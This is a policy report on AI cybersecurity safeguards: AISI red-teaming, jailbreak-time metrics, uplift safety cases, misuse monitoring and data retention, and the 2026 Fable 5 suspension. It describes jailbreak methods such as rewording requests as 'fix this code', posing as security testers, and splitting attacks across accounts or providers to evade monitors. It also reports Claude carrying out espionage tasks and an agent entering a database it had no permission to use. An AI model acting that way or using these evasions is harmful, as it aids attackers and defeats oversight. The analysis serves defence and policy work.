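AISI tested OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response to each set of findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

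OpenAI argued that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would have to put in rapidly increasing effort. AISI's jailbreaks worked across many turns, which removes most of that added effort and undercuts this part of OpenAI's reasoning. That leaves OpenAI relying on monitoring and account bans to catch the attacker. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's system flagged 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of the biological ones.

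AISI had advantages that criminals lack. Like the private testers, it could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels, and it also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI let AISI switch off some protections to test the others separately, and gave it versions of the model with certain guardrails removed. Such access is the right choice before release because it helps testers find more faults in a given time. It also means that "within hours" probably understates how long an outsider would need.

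OpenAI could still defend the release on the grounds that some universal jailbreaks are likely in any model, and that it thought GPT-5.6 would help people repair software more than it would help them attack it. This defense relies on the model's benefits and on later detection, so it doesn't support a claim that skilled attackers would find the safeguards hard to break.

### Hours to a jailbreak as a measure

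The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked progress in safeguards across models by measuring how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

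As of late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no newer edition of the trends report. Later figures come from tests of individual models.

| System | Subject | AISI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
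| Fable 5, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | Progress, but no universal jailbreak, in a brief window |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

The rise in the first two rows is real progress, but it comes from just two models. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so that figure mostly measures how long it took to look up and apply a known method. The 2026 rows cover a different subject and different kinds of access, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

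In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, calls the time taken to break a model's safeguards "a pretty rough metric". His team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful requests. A developer that reports only the result for the better-defended subject can make the whole model look safe. The time also varied between companies, from around half an hour to five hours for recent models.

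Attackers also improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does most of the searching, finding a jailbreak can take far fewer hours of human work even if the safeguards haven't changed. Developers would then have to report computing time and cost as well.

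A successful jailbreak does not necessarily cause much harm. AISI's trend measures whether the model complies, not whether a novice could understand and use the answer. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But a novice could use an attack that somebody else publishes, so the time to the first public jailbreak may matter more than the time an average attacker would need.

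A developer can't count on a more capable model being harder to break. In a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a general science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. AISI attributes progress in robustness mainly to the effort companies put into their defences. Each new model therefore needs its own test. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. But AISI often broke GPT-5.6 within hours, so a model several times harder to break could still take an expert only a day or two.

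### From hours to risk in a safety case

The time needed to jailbreak an AI model is useful for a release decision when compared with the time the model would save an attacker. Clymer and colleagues make this comparison with an uplift model, which calculates how much extra harm to expect because the AI model is available.

They start with what an attacker could do without safeguards. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day. After r requests, r/Q days have passed and the attacker has some chance of success. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same point later, because getting those requests answered takes an extra E(r) days of evasion. In symbols:

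p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time, and E(r) comes from the red team's results. Experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they are willing to continue and how much damage a success would cause. The expected harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. The uplift is this figure minus the harm expected without an AI model.

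A made-up example shows how the delay reduces risk. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and an unguarded model gives each of them a 10% chance of success after 20 days. For simplicity, assume that they have no chance before then and gain nothing by continuing. If half of them would persist for 20 days, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, and only one person in ten would persist for 60, the expected number falls to 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year. If the expected number without an AI model is 0.05, the safeguards reduce the model's uplift from 0.45 to 0.05 successes a year.

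The safeguards in this example reduce risk by making most people give up, though success is still possible. The same 40 days would reduce the risk much less against a group willing to work for a year.

A safety case puts such an estimate into a larger argument. The main claim is that the guarded model keeps expected harm below a set threshold. To support it, the developer has to show that:

- the test requests and testers represent the threat, or are harder to defend against than the real one;
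- the estimated risk is below the threshold and will stay there for the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly fail;
- staff will repair the safeguards or restrict access within that month;
- the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment.

The one-month repair time is an arbitrary example. Clymer and colleagues check it by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. In their simulation, risk takes three months to pass the threshold because each attacker needs time to make progress, so a repair within one month is fast enough. The three-month result depends on the numbers they chose, so a developer can't rely on it without estimating those numbers for its own deployment.

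#### Where the argument is weak

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can compensate with cautious estimates. One assumption is that attackers ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. Someone who meets a filter will probably look for questions it doesn't catch, which could make E(r) too high. Another is that attackers gain little from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. This is plausible for a novice who has to do laboratory work between questions, but less so for someone running many agents at once.

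The model also assumes that attempts are independent, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people try. A published jailbreak could violate both assumptions by helping many attackers at once and attracting new ones.

The expert estimates may be the weakest part, since nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack or how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose pessimistic values, but if it does so for every estimate, the calculation may show unacceptable risk from models that are quite safe. The calculation is probably most useful for finding which estimate the decision depends on. If doubling the number of attempts pushes the risk over the threshold, a precise figure from the red team is not enough reason to consider the release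 safe.

The method fits threats that develop slowly and need many requests. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice must spend at least two weeks on an attempt, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be over well before a one-month repair deadline, especially if an AI agent carries them out. Because repairs could come too late, a developer facing that threat needs much stronger evidence before release that attackers will not find a universal jailbreak, or it has to keep the dangerous ability away from the public.

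## Monitoring use after release

When an attacker gets past the real-time classifiers, as AISI did with GPT-5.6, the developer has to detect the misuse afterwards. Monitoring means reviewing records of past use, which can also reveal misuse in which each request looked harmless on its own. This requires stored records, but many business customers had contracts under which no one kept any.

### What a monitoring requirement has to specify

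A developer could meet a condition such as "We will monitor for misuse" by having one employee read a few conversations a month. Outsiders can check a condition only if the developer answers six questions in it. For its strongest models, Anthropic gives most of the answers in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and *Covered Models*. The second document lists the models under special rules, including those released in November 2026.

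| Question | Anthropic's answer for Fable and Mythos models | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which traffic? | All prompts and answers, including use through cloud companies | Some customers have a temporary exemption |
| How long do records last? | At least 30 days | The upper limit for flagged conversations |
| What counts as a signal? | Content that automated systems flag as potentially harmful | The thresholds and error rates |
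| Who reviews it? | Software first, then a small set of approved staff | How many flags staff can handle |
| How fast? | No stated deadline | Everything |
| What follows? | A warning, a suspension or a ban | Which breach leads to which penalty |

The missing deadline is the largest gap. For Claude Opus 4's weapons safeguards, Anthropic committed in 2025 to investigate any change that seriously weakened its case for them and to take corrective action within 30 days. Thirty days may be acceptable when the threat is a weapons project lasting months, but it is far too slow for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a break-in in which criminals went from a single stolen developer token (a code that works like a password) to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Each kind of harm should therefore have its own deadline, based on the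 threat model.

Anthropic's 2025 standard also required the company to state in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. Unless this is settled beforehand, a monitoring team can describe almost anything it finds as normal.

### From a stored conversation to a ban

Classifiers do the first review of stored conversations. They can be larger and slower than the classifiers that block requests, because no user is waiting for an answer. They can also compare requests with one another, which helps them detect attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A single variation may look like an oddly worded question, but hundreds in a row are easy to recognize as an attack.

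How an account organises its work can be a better sign of dangerous use than the difficulty of its requests. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the way users coordinated many steps and tools, rather than their technical skill, now set the most dangerous ones apart. It then extended its detection to cover the high-risk behaviour it had found.

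People investigate some of what the software flags. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a business customer's retained conversations, but a flag can give an approved reviewer controlled access. Reviewers cannot alter the log that records each access. Human judgement matters because most flags are probably false when misuse is rare. According to SC Media, OpenAI also combines automated and human review, and weighs severity, repeat behaviour and its legal obligations.

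Some evidence never appears in a developer's own records. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and leaked API keys, especially keys from organisations exempt from its filters. These firms might find a jailbreak on sale before anyone has used it.

A ban ends the process for an account, but the person behind it may have other accounts or open new ones.

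### Many attempts and many accounts

Those extra accounts help an attacker keep access. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring catches 5% of an attacker's attempts and that the developer closes an account at the first catch. An attacker who makes 60 attempts from one account has about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of never being caught. If the attacker instead makes three attempts from each of 20 accounts, each account has about an 86% chance (0.95^3) of staying open.

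An account limited to n attempts makes an average of (1 − 0.95^n)/0.05 attempts before the developer closes it or it reaches the limit. This formula gives the last column below.

| Arrangement | Chance that nothing is caught | Accounts still open at the end | Attempts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 5% | 0.05 of 1 | 19 of 60 |
| 20 accounts, treated separately | 5% | 17 of 20 | 57 of 60 |
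| 20 accounts, all closed after one catch | 5% | 0.9 of 20 | 19 of 60 |

The developer is equally likely to catch something in all three cases, but how much the catch achieves differs. If it leads the developer to the other 19 accounts, through payment details, network addresses or similar prompts, spreading the attempts gains the attacker nothing. Otherwise the attacker loses about three accounts and completes almost the whole plan. Linking accounts more accurately can therefore help more than improving the classifier, although a developer that links accounts wrongly will ban harmless people who, for example, share a university network.

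The calculation favors the developer in two ways. It treats the attempts as independent, but a monitor that misses a method once may miss it every time. It also assumes the developer closes the account immediately. If a review takes a week, the attacker can finish all 60 attempts first.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In the best-known case of misuse that a developer found by monitoring, the attackers also split up the attack, this time by task. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic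 confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

The attackers chose the targets and built software that gave Claude the work in small pieces, such as scanning a system or testing whether a password worked. Each piece looked legitimate by itself. They also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software kept track of the attack and combined the results of many sessions. Claude mapped networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

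The pretence worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. Anthropic wrote that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but did not specify the signal. Its analysis mentions two patterns that a monitor could look for. At the peak, the attackers made thousands of requests, often several per second. They also fed in far more data than Claude wrote in reply, which fits an agent reading stolen files better than a person asking for explanations.

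Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic gave no start date for the operation, so outsiders cannot work out how long the attackers were active before anyone noticed. That figure matters more for judging the monitoring than the length of the investigation.

Some outside security researchers doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic described, and complained that the company had published too little for anyone to check. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but the true share may well be lower. The company could see only what happened in Claude, so its estimate probably leaves out work the attackers did by hand or with other tools. Claude also invented some credentials and presented public information as secret discoveries,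 so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic also corrected its online summary the day after publication, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that defenders could search for in their own logs. It also published little evidence for its attribution to China. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques, more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus" actor in its entry.

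These are good reasons to be unsure who was responsible and how new the attack was. They matter less for judging monitoring, because even a much less autonomous attack would have got past checks on single requests and reached some of its targets. Anthropic has since published more details that others can check. Its September 2026 account of a Russian espionage group names the malware, includes technical indicators and cites a July Microsoft report on the same method of attack.

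### The 30-day rule and the businesses that objected

Finding a pattern like this requires records from many sessions. But before June 2026, many businesses used Claude under zero data retention, which means the developer keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. On June 9 Anthropic ended that option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Businesses could keep zero retention for older models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

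Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) noted that the rule overrode agreements customers had negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned people in those fields to consider the change before processing another sensitive document. The change is a problem for them even if Anthropic can be trusted, because a law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will hold their documents, and the law may limit who can see a bank's confidential information. Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it.

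Forrester also worried that the 30 days put safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility", because the number matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with officials before release. The match is weak evidence of a connection, since the order covered access to models, not to customers' conversations. The broader worry about government access is stronger, because Anthropic keeps data for longer when the law requires it, and keeping data makes it possible for others to demand it.

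Anthropic had tried to answer such concerns at the launch by promising not to train models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, to log all human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. It also argued that the records would help it reduce false positives. In September it made a larger concession in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which accepts that the customer can hold the records. Anthropic still defends the need to compare activity across time and accounts, partly because attackers who steal a customer's credentials are hard to detect any other way.

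Under this arrangement, a customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of them for serious misuse and stolen credentials. It sends any alert to the customer, whose own staff investigate. The alerts contain no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, which reported the start of a public beta in late November. (Anthropic calls each alert a "Safety Case", but it is unrelated to the safety cases that developers write to justify a release.)

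In November, Anthropic's default was still to retain data for 30 days. Eligible customers could use Fable models with zero retention for internal work, but only until the new system was ready for them. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

OpenAI announced a similar system two weeks before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns in records that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem and can act against the account, but its staff cannot read the content. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them. A customer that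 wants to appeal can choose to share the content.

Both systems support the critics on one point, since they imply that the developer need not hold the records itself. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, which helps when a thief is using a bank's API key, because the bank will want to know and can investigate better than Anthropic could. But a customer that is itself the attacker will ignore the alert. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives its own signal. An assessor should ask whether Anthropic receives one too, and what it does when a customer fails to respond. Anthropic also does not train its classifiers on these customers' records, so a new attack in their traffic may do little to improve protection for anyone else.

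The 30-day window has limits even for customers who accept it. If someone spread a weapons project over many months and asked only a few questions each month, the window would never contain more than a few of those questions. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer, but that helps only if an early question triggers a flag.

### Gaps in coverage

Selling a model through cloud companies splits the record of its use. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that resells access to models, Amazon holds the retained data, and Google does the same for customers of its cloud. Under the new arrangement, Amazon and Google also run the safeguards on those services. An attacker with one account at Anthropic and another at Amazon therefore leaves records at two companies. Unless the companies exchange signals about accounts, the attacker gains the advantage that 20 separate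 accounts gave in the calculation.

When Anthropic retains no records of a customer's use, it only checks each request on its own. Anthropic can withdraw a customer's exemption after misuse, but it may have to learn of the misuse from someone else. The exemption can also extend beyond the original customer, because Anthropic lets some companies that build products on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers.

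An attacker can use several developers' models in one project. Each developer might then see only requests that look harmless, with the harmful purpose visible only to someone who had them all. Anthropic acknowledged this limit on monitoring in the espionage case, where it could not see what the group might have done with other models.

Agents make ordinary warning signs less useful. Thousands of requests in an hour would be strange for a person, but a legitimate coding agent may well make that many. The account holder may also know nothing about the misuse. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a legitimate business's API key, so their requests appeared to come from that business. They used the key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into one of them, a French retail chain.

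An agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database it has no permission to use. Anthropic's new monitoring covers this too. Banning the user would make little sense in such a case, so a monitoring requirement needs a separate procedure for stopping the task and quickly telling the customer.

### Sharing signals between companies

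A person banned by one developer can go to another the same day. Anthropic writes that it shares intelligence with the authorities and with industry partners "where appropriate", but an outsider cannot tell from its September report which companies it warned, what the warnings contained or how long they took to arrive.

Companies could share an attacker's web domains, malware signatures and stolen API keys without exposing anyone's conversations, and other developers could use them to search their own records. MITRE's entry on the espionage campaign helps more slowly, by describing the attackers' methods in terms that defenders everywhere use. Names and payment details would be more useful for linking accounts, but a mistaken report could then shut an innocent person out of several services at once.

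The companies are also rivals. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic is unlikely to tell those firms how it detects misuse, although attackers can use their models too.

A requirement to share signals of misuse should name the recipients, the types of data and a deadline that starts when staff confirm serious misuse. An auditor could check whether the deadline was met by comparing the time of confirmation with the time of each message.

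### Which published figures show an effect

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million its January edition reported for the previous six months. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts. The total also includes accounts banned for breaking ordinary terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country. It shows that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale, but gives almost no information about dangerous misuse.

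Appeals are more informative about mistakes. In the same half-year, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, or about 4%. Anthropic may be reviewing appeals more generously, or it may be banning more people wrongly. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because most banned users never appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases.

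Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About 84% came from matching uploads against known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. An outside body can follow up each report. The figures do not show how many new images the classifier missed.

Anthropic's September report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, which concerned illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with the stricter safeguards working, but the public had Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new. Attackers may also have found the older models good enough.

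To measure directly how much misuse its monitoring catches, a developer needs attacks it already knows about. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic knows who they are, so it can calculate what share of them the monitor catches and how many attempts they make before it does. These two figures would replace the invented 5% in the calculation above. Developers should also publish the time between the first misuse and the ban for each serious case. One of the few published figures of this kind is the three weeks for which criminals used a stolen API key, which suggests that monitoring can be slow even when the attacker is breaking into other companies.

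## Fixing, rolling back or withdrawing a model

When monitoring or an outside report reveals a problem, the developer must decide how much of the service to change and how fast. It can repair one filter while users keep their access, or cut off every user. In June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic into cutting off every Fable 5 user three days after launch, over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

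### Four responses

| Response | What the developer changes | What users lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | A classifier or an instruction to the model | Some harmless requests, if the filter gets broader | Fable 5's new classifier, June 2026 |
| Restriction | One feature, or access for one group | That feature or that access | Limits on image editing with Grok, January 2026 |
| Rollback | The model, back to an earlier version | The newest version | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
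| Suspension | Access to the whole model | The model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

Anthropic planned for both fast and slow repairs to the weapons filters on Claude Opus 4. It could often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but an attack that exposed a basic weakness might need a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months. The choice between them depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it preserves the model's abilities, how many questions it works on, and how much the repair would burden the company and its legitimate users. If a serious flaw needs the slower repair, the developer has to restrict or suspend something in the meantime.

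A rollback needs an earlier version that still runs and doesn't have the same fault. A restriction only works if the developer can identify the group it wants to exclude. Some weeks before the Fable 5 launch, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes a source who says Anthropic did so quickly. That was easy because Anthropic had approved each Mythos customer by name.

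### What a trigger has to state

A usable trigger states what evidence counts, who judges it, who stands in if that person is away, how soon they must act, what they will do and what would end the measure. An invented trigger for a model like Fable 5 might read: "If two evaluators reproduce a jailbreak that finds software flaws which three named public models miss, the duty manager sends all security work to the weaker model within one hour. If the jailbreak works on most kinds of attack, the manager suspends the model." An auditor could check each part against the company's records.

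More disruptive responses should require stronger evidence. A few hours of extra fallbacks do little damage, so an unconfirmed report can justify them. A suspension lasting weeks should require a reproduced result.

A trigger also depends on the report reaching someone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that most developers offer no proper way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a better channel for Fable 5, which lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It was also setting up a team to watch the main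 reporting channels around the clock.

### Fable 5 from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read their paper and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the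 model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

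Anthropic and the government describe the next day differently. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In both accounts, Anthropic asked for more information and did not agree to withdraw the model.

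At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

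The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Amodei had called Lutnick that evening after realising that the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

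### The government's grounds and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to.

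Less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the order, so any evaluation prompted by the jailbreak must have been quick. Officials were already worried about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pushed for emergency export controls before the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 Mythos users, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of links to China. The company named in reports denied any such links. If this was a large part of the government's concern, suspending Fable 5 was a poor remedy, since officials could have asked Anthropic to remove particular Mythos customers.

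Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and argues that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested the findings on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the one exploit demonstration.

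This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the same wording could have got from Fable 5 on harder code, because Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in that report. Anthropic's filters are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models miss, and "fix this code" might have got past the filters in those cases too. A direct test would be to give Fable 5 software with flaws that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed, ask it to fix the code, and count how many of those flaws it repaired.

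Most outside security experts who spoke up sided with Anthropic. Roughly 100 signed an open letter objecting that the order took the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Luta Security argues that the researchers' requests were ordinary defensive work and that blocking them would make the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence about how defenders use these models than about this jailbreak.

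Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Senator Mark Warner accepts that some models may need export restrictions, but he told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

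In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi considers the jailbreak harmless and the government's demand unjustified, but thinks Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down while it contested the demand. He wants developers to get into the habit of withdrawing a model when a government raises a security concern, because one day such a concern will be justified.

That is persuasive for a pause of a day or two, which does little lasting damage, but less so for an open-ended suspension with no stated reason, since anyone who could alarm an official could then shut down a competitor's product. Fable 5 already sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have offered to send all security-related coding there for a few days, though officials might have refused. After the letter arrived, the offer would not have satisfied the order, which depended on who the user was,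 not on what the model would do.

### Scoring the jailbreak

Part of the dispute was that the two sides had no common measure of a jailbreak's severity. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then raise the level, for example if no fix will be available soon, but cannot lower it.

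Anthropic gives no score for the Amazon jailbreak. Applying the draft rules gives roughly this result:

| Criterion | What the Amazon jailbreak offered | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Flaws and an exploit that weaker public models could also produce | 0 |
| Breadth | Several flaws, some known and some planted | Above 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | A simple rewording, followed by several manual steps | Medium |
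| Discoverability | Easy to guess, and in the press within days | At or near the top |

Under the draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak rates CJS-0. This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. But if the harder test had shown that "fix this code" let Fable 5 find even a few flaws that other models miss, the capability gain would be at least 1 and the other three scores would also count. Two of those might be fairly high because the trick is so simple, so the rating could jump by more than one level.

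The result therefore depends mostly on which other tools the assessor compares the model with, and on whether the assessor scores only what the researchers demonstrated or also what the method could probably do. The government seems to have considered what could happen if Fable 5's safeguards failed, while Anthropic scored the answers in the report. The government's approach would justify action against almost any powerful model, since every model has some jailbreaks. Anthropic's approach can miss a serious weakness if the first person to find it tried it on easy examples.

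Anthropic also wrote the scale after a dispute about its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a low grade protects the developer's reputation. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company and publish how long repairs take. Software security has had a similar body since 1988. A clearinghouse could have tested the prompts from Amazon's jailbreak on several companies' models before anyone called the White House.

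### The repair and the return

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks had stalled. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials were demanding safeguards that no one could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, but a narrower demand, to block the technique in the report, was achievable.

A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The final version included a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

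Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is unclear why the old ones justified a suspension. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the official's account of the rejected repair.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* points out that defenders do this routine work all day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the fix took a useful ability away from defenders and very little from attackers. It may have been worth doing to get the model back, but it probably did security more harm than good.

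Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but many foreign Mythos partners were still waiting for access.

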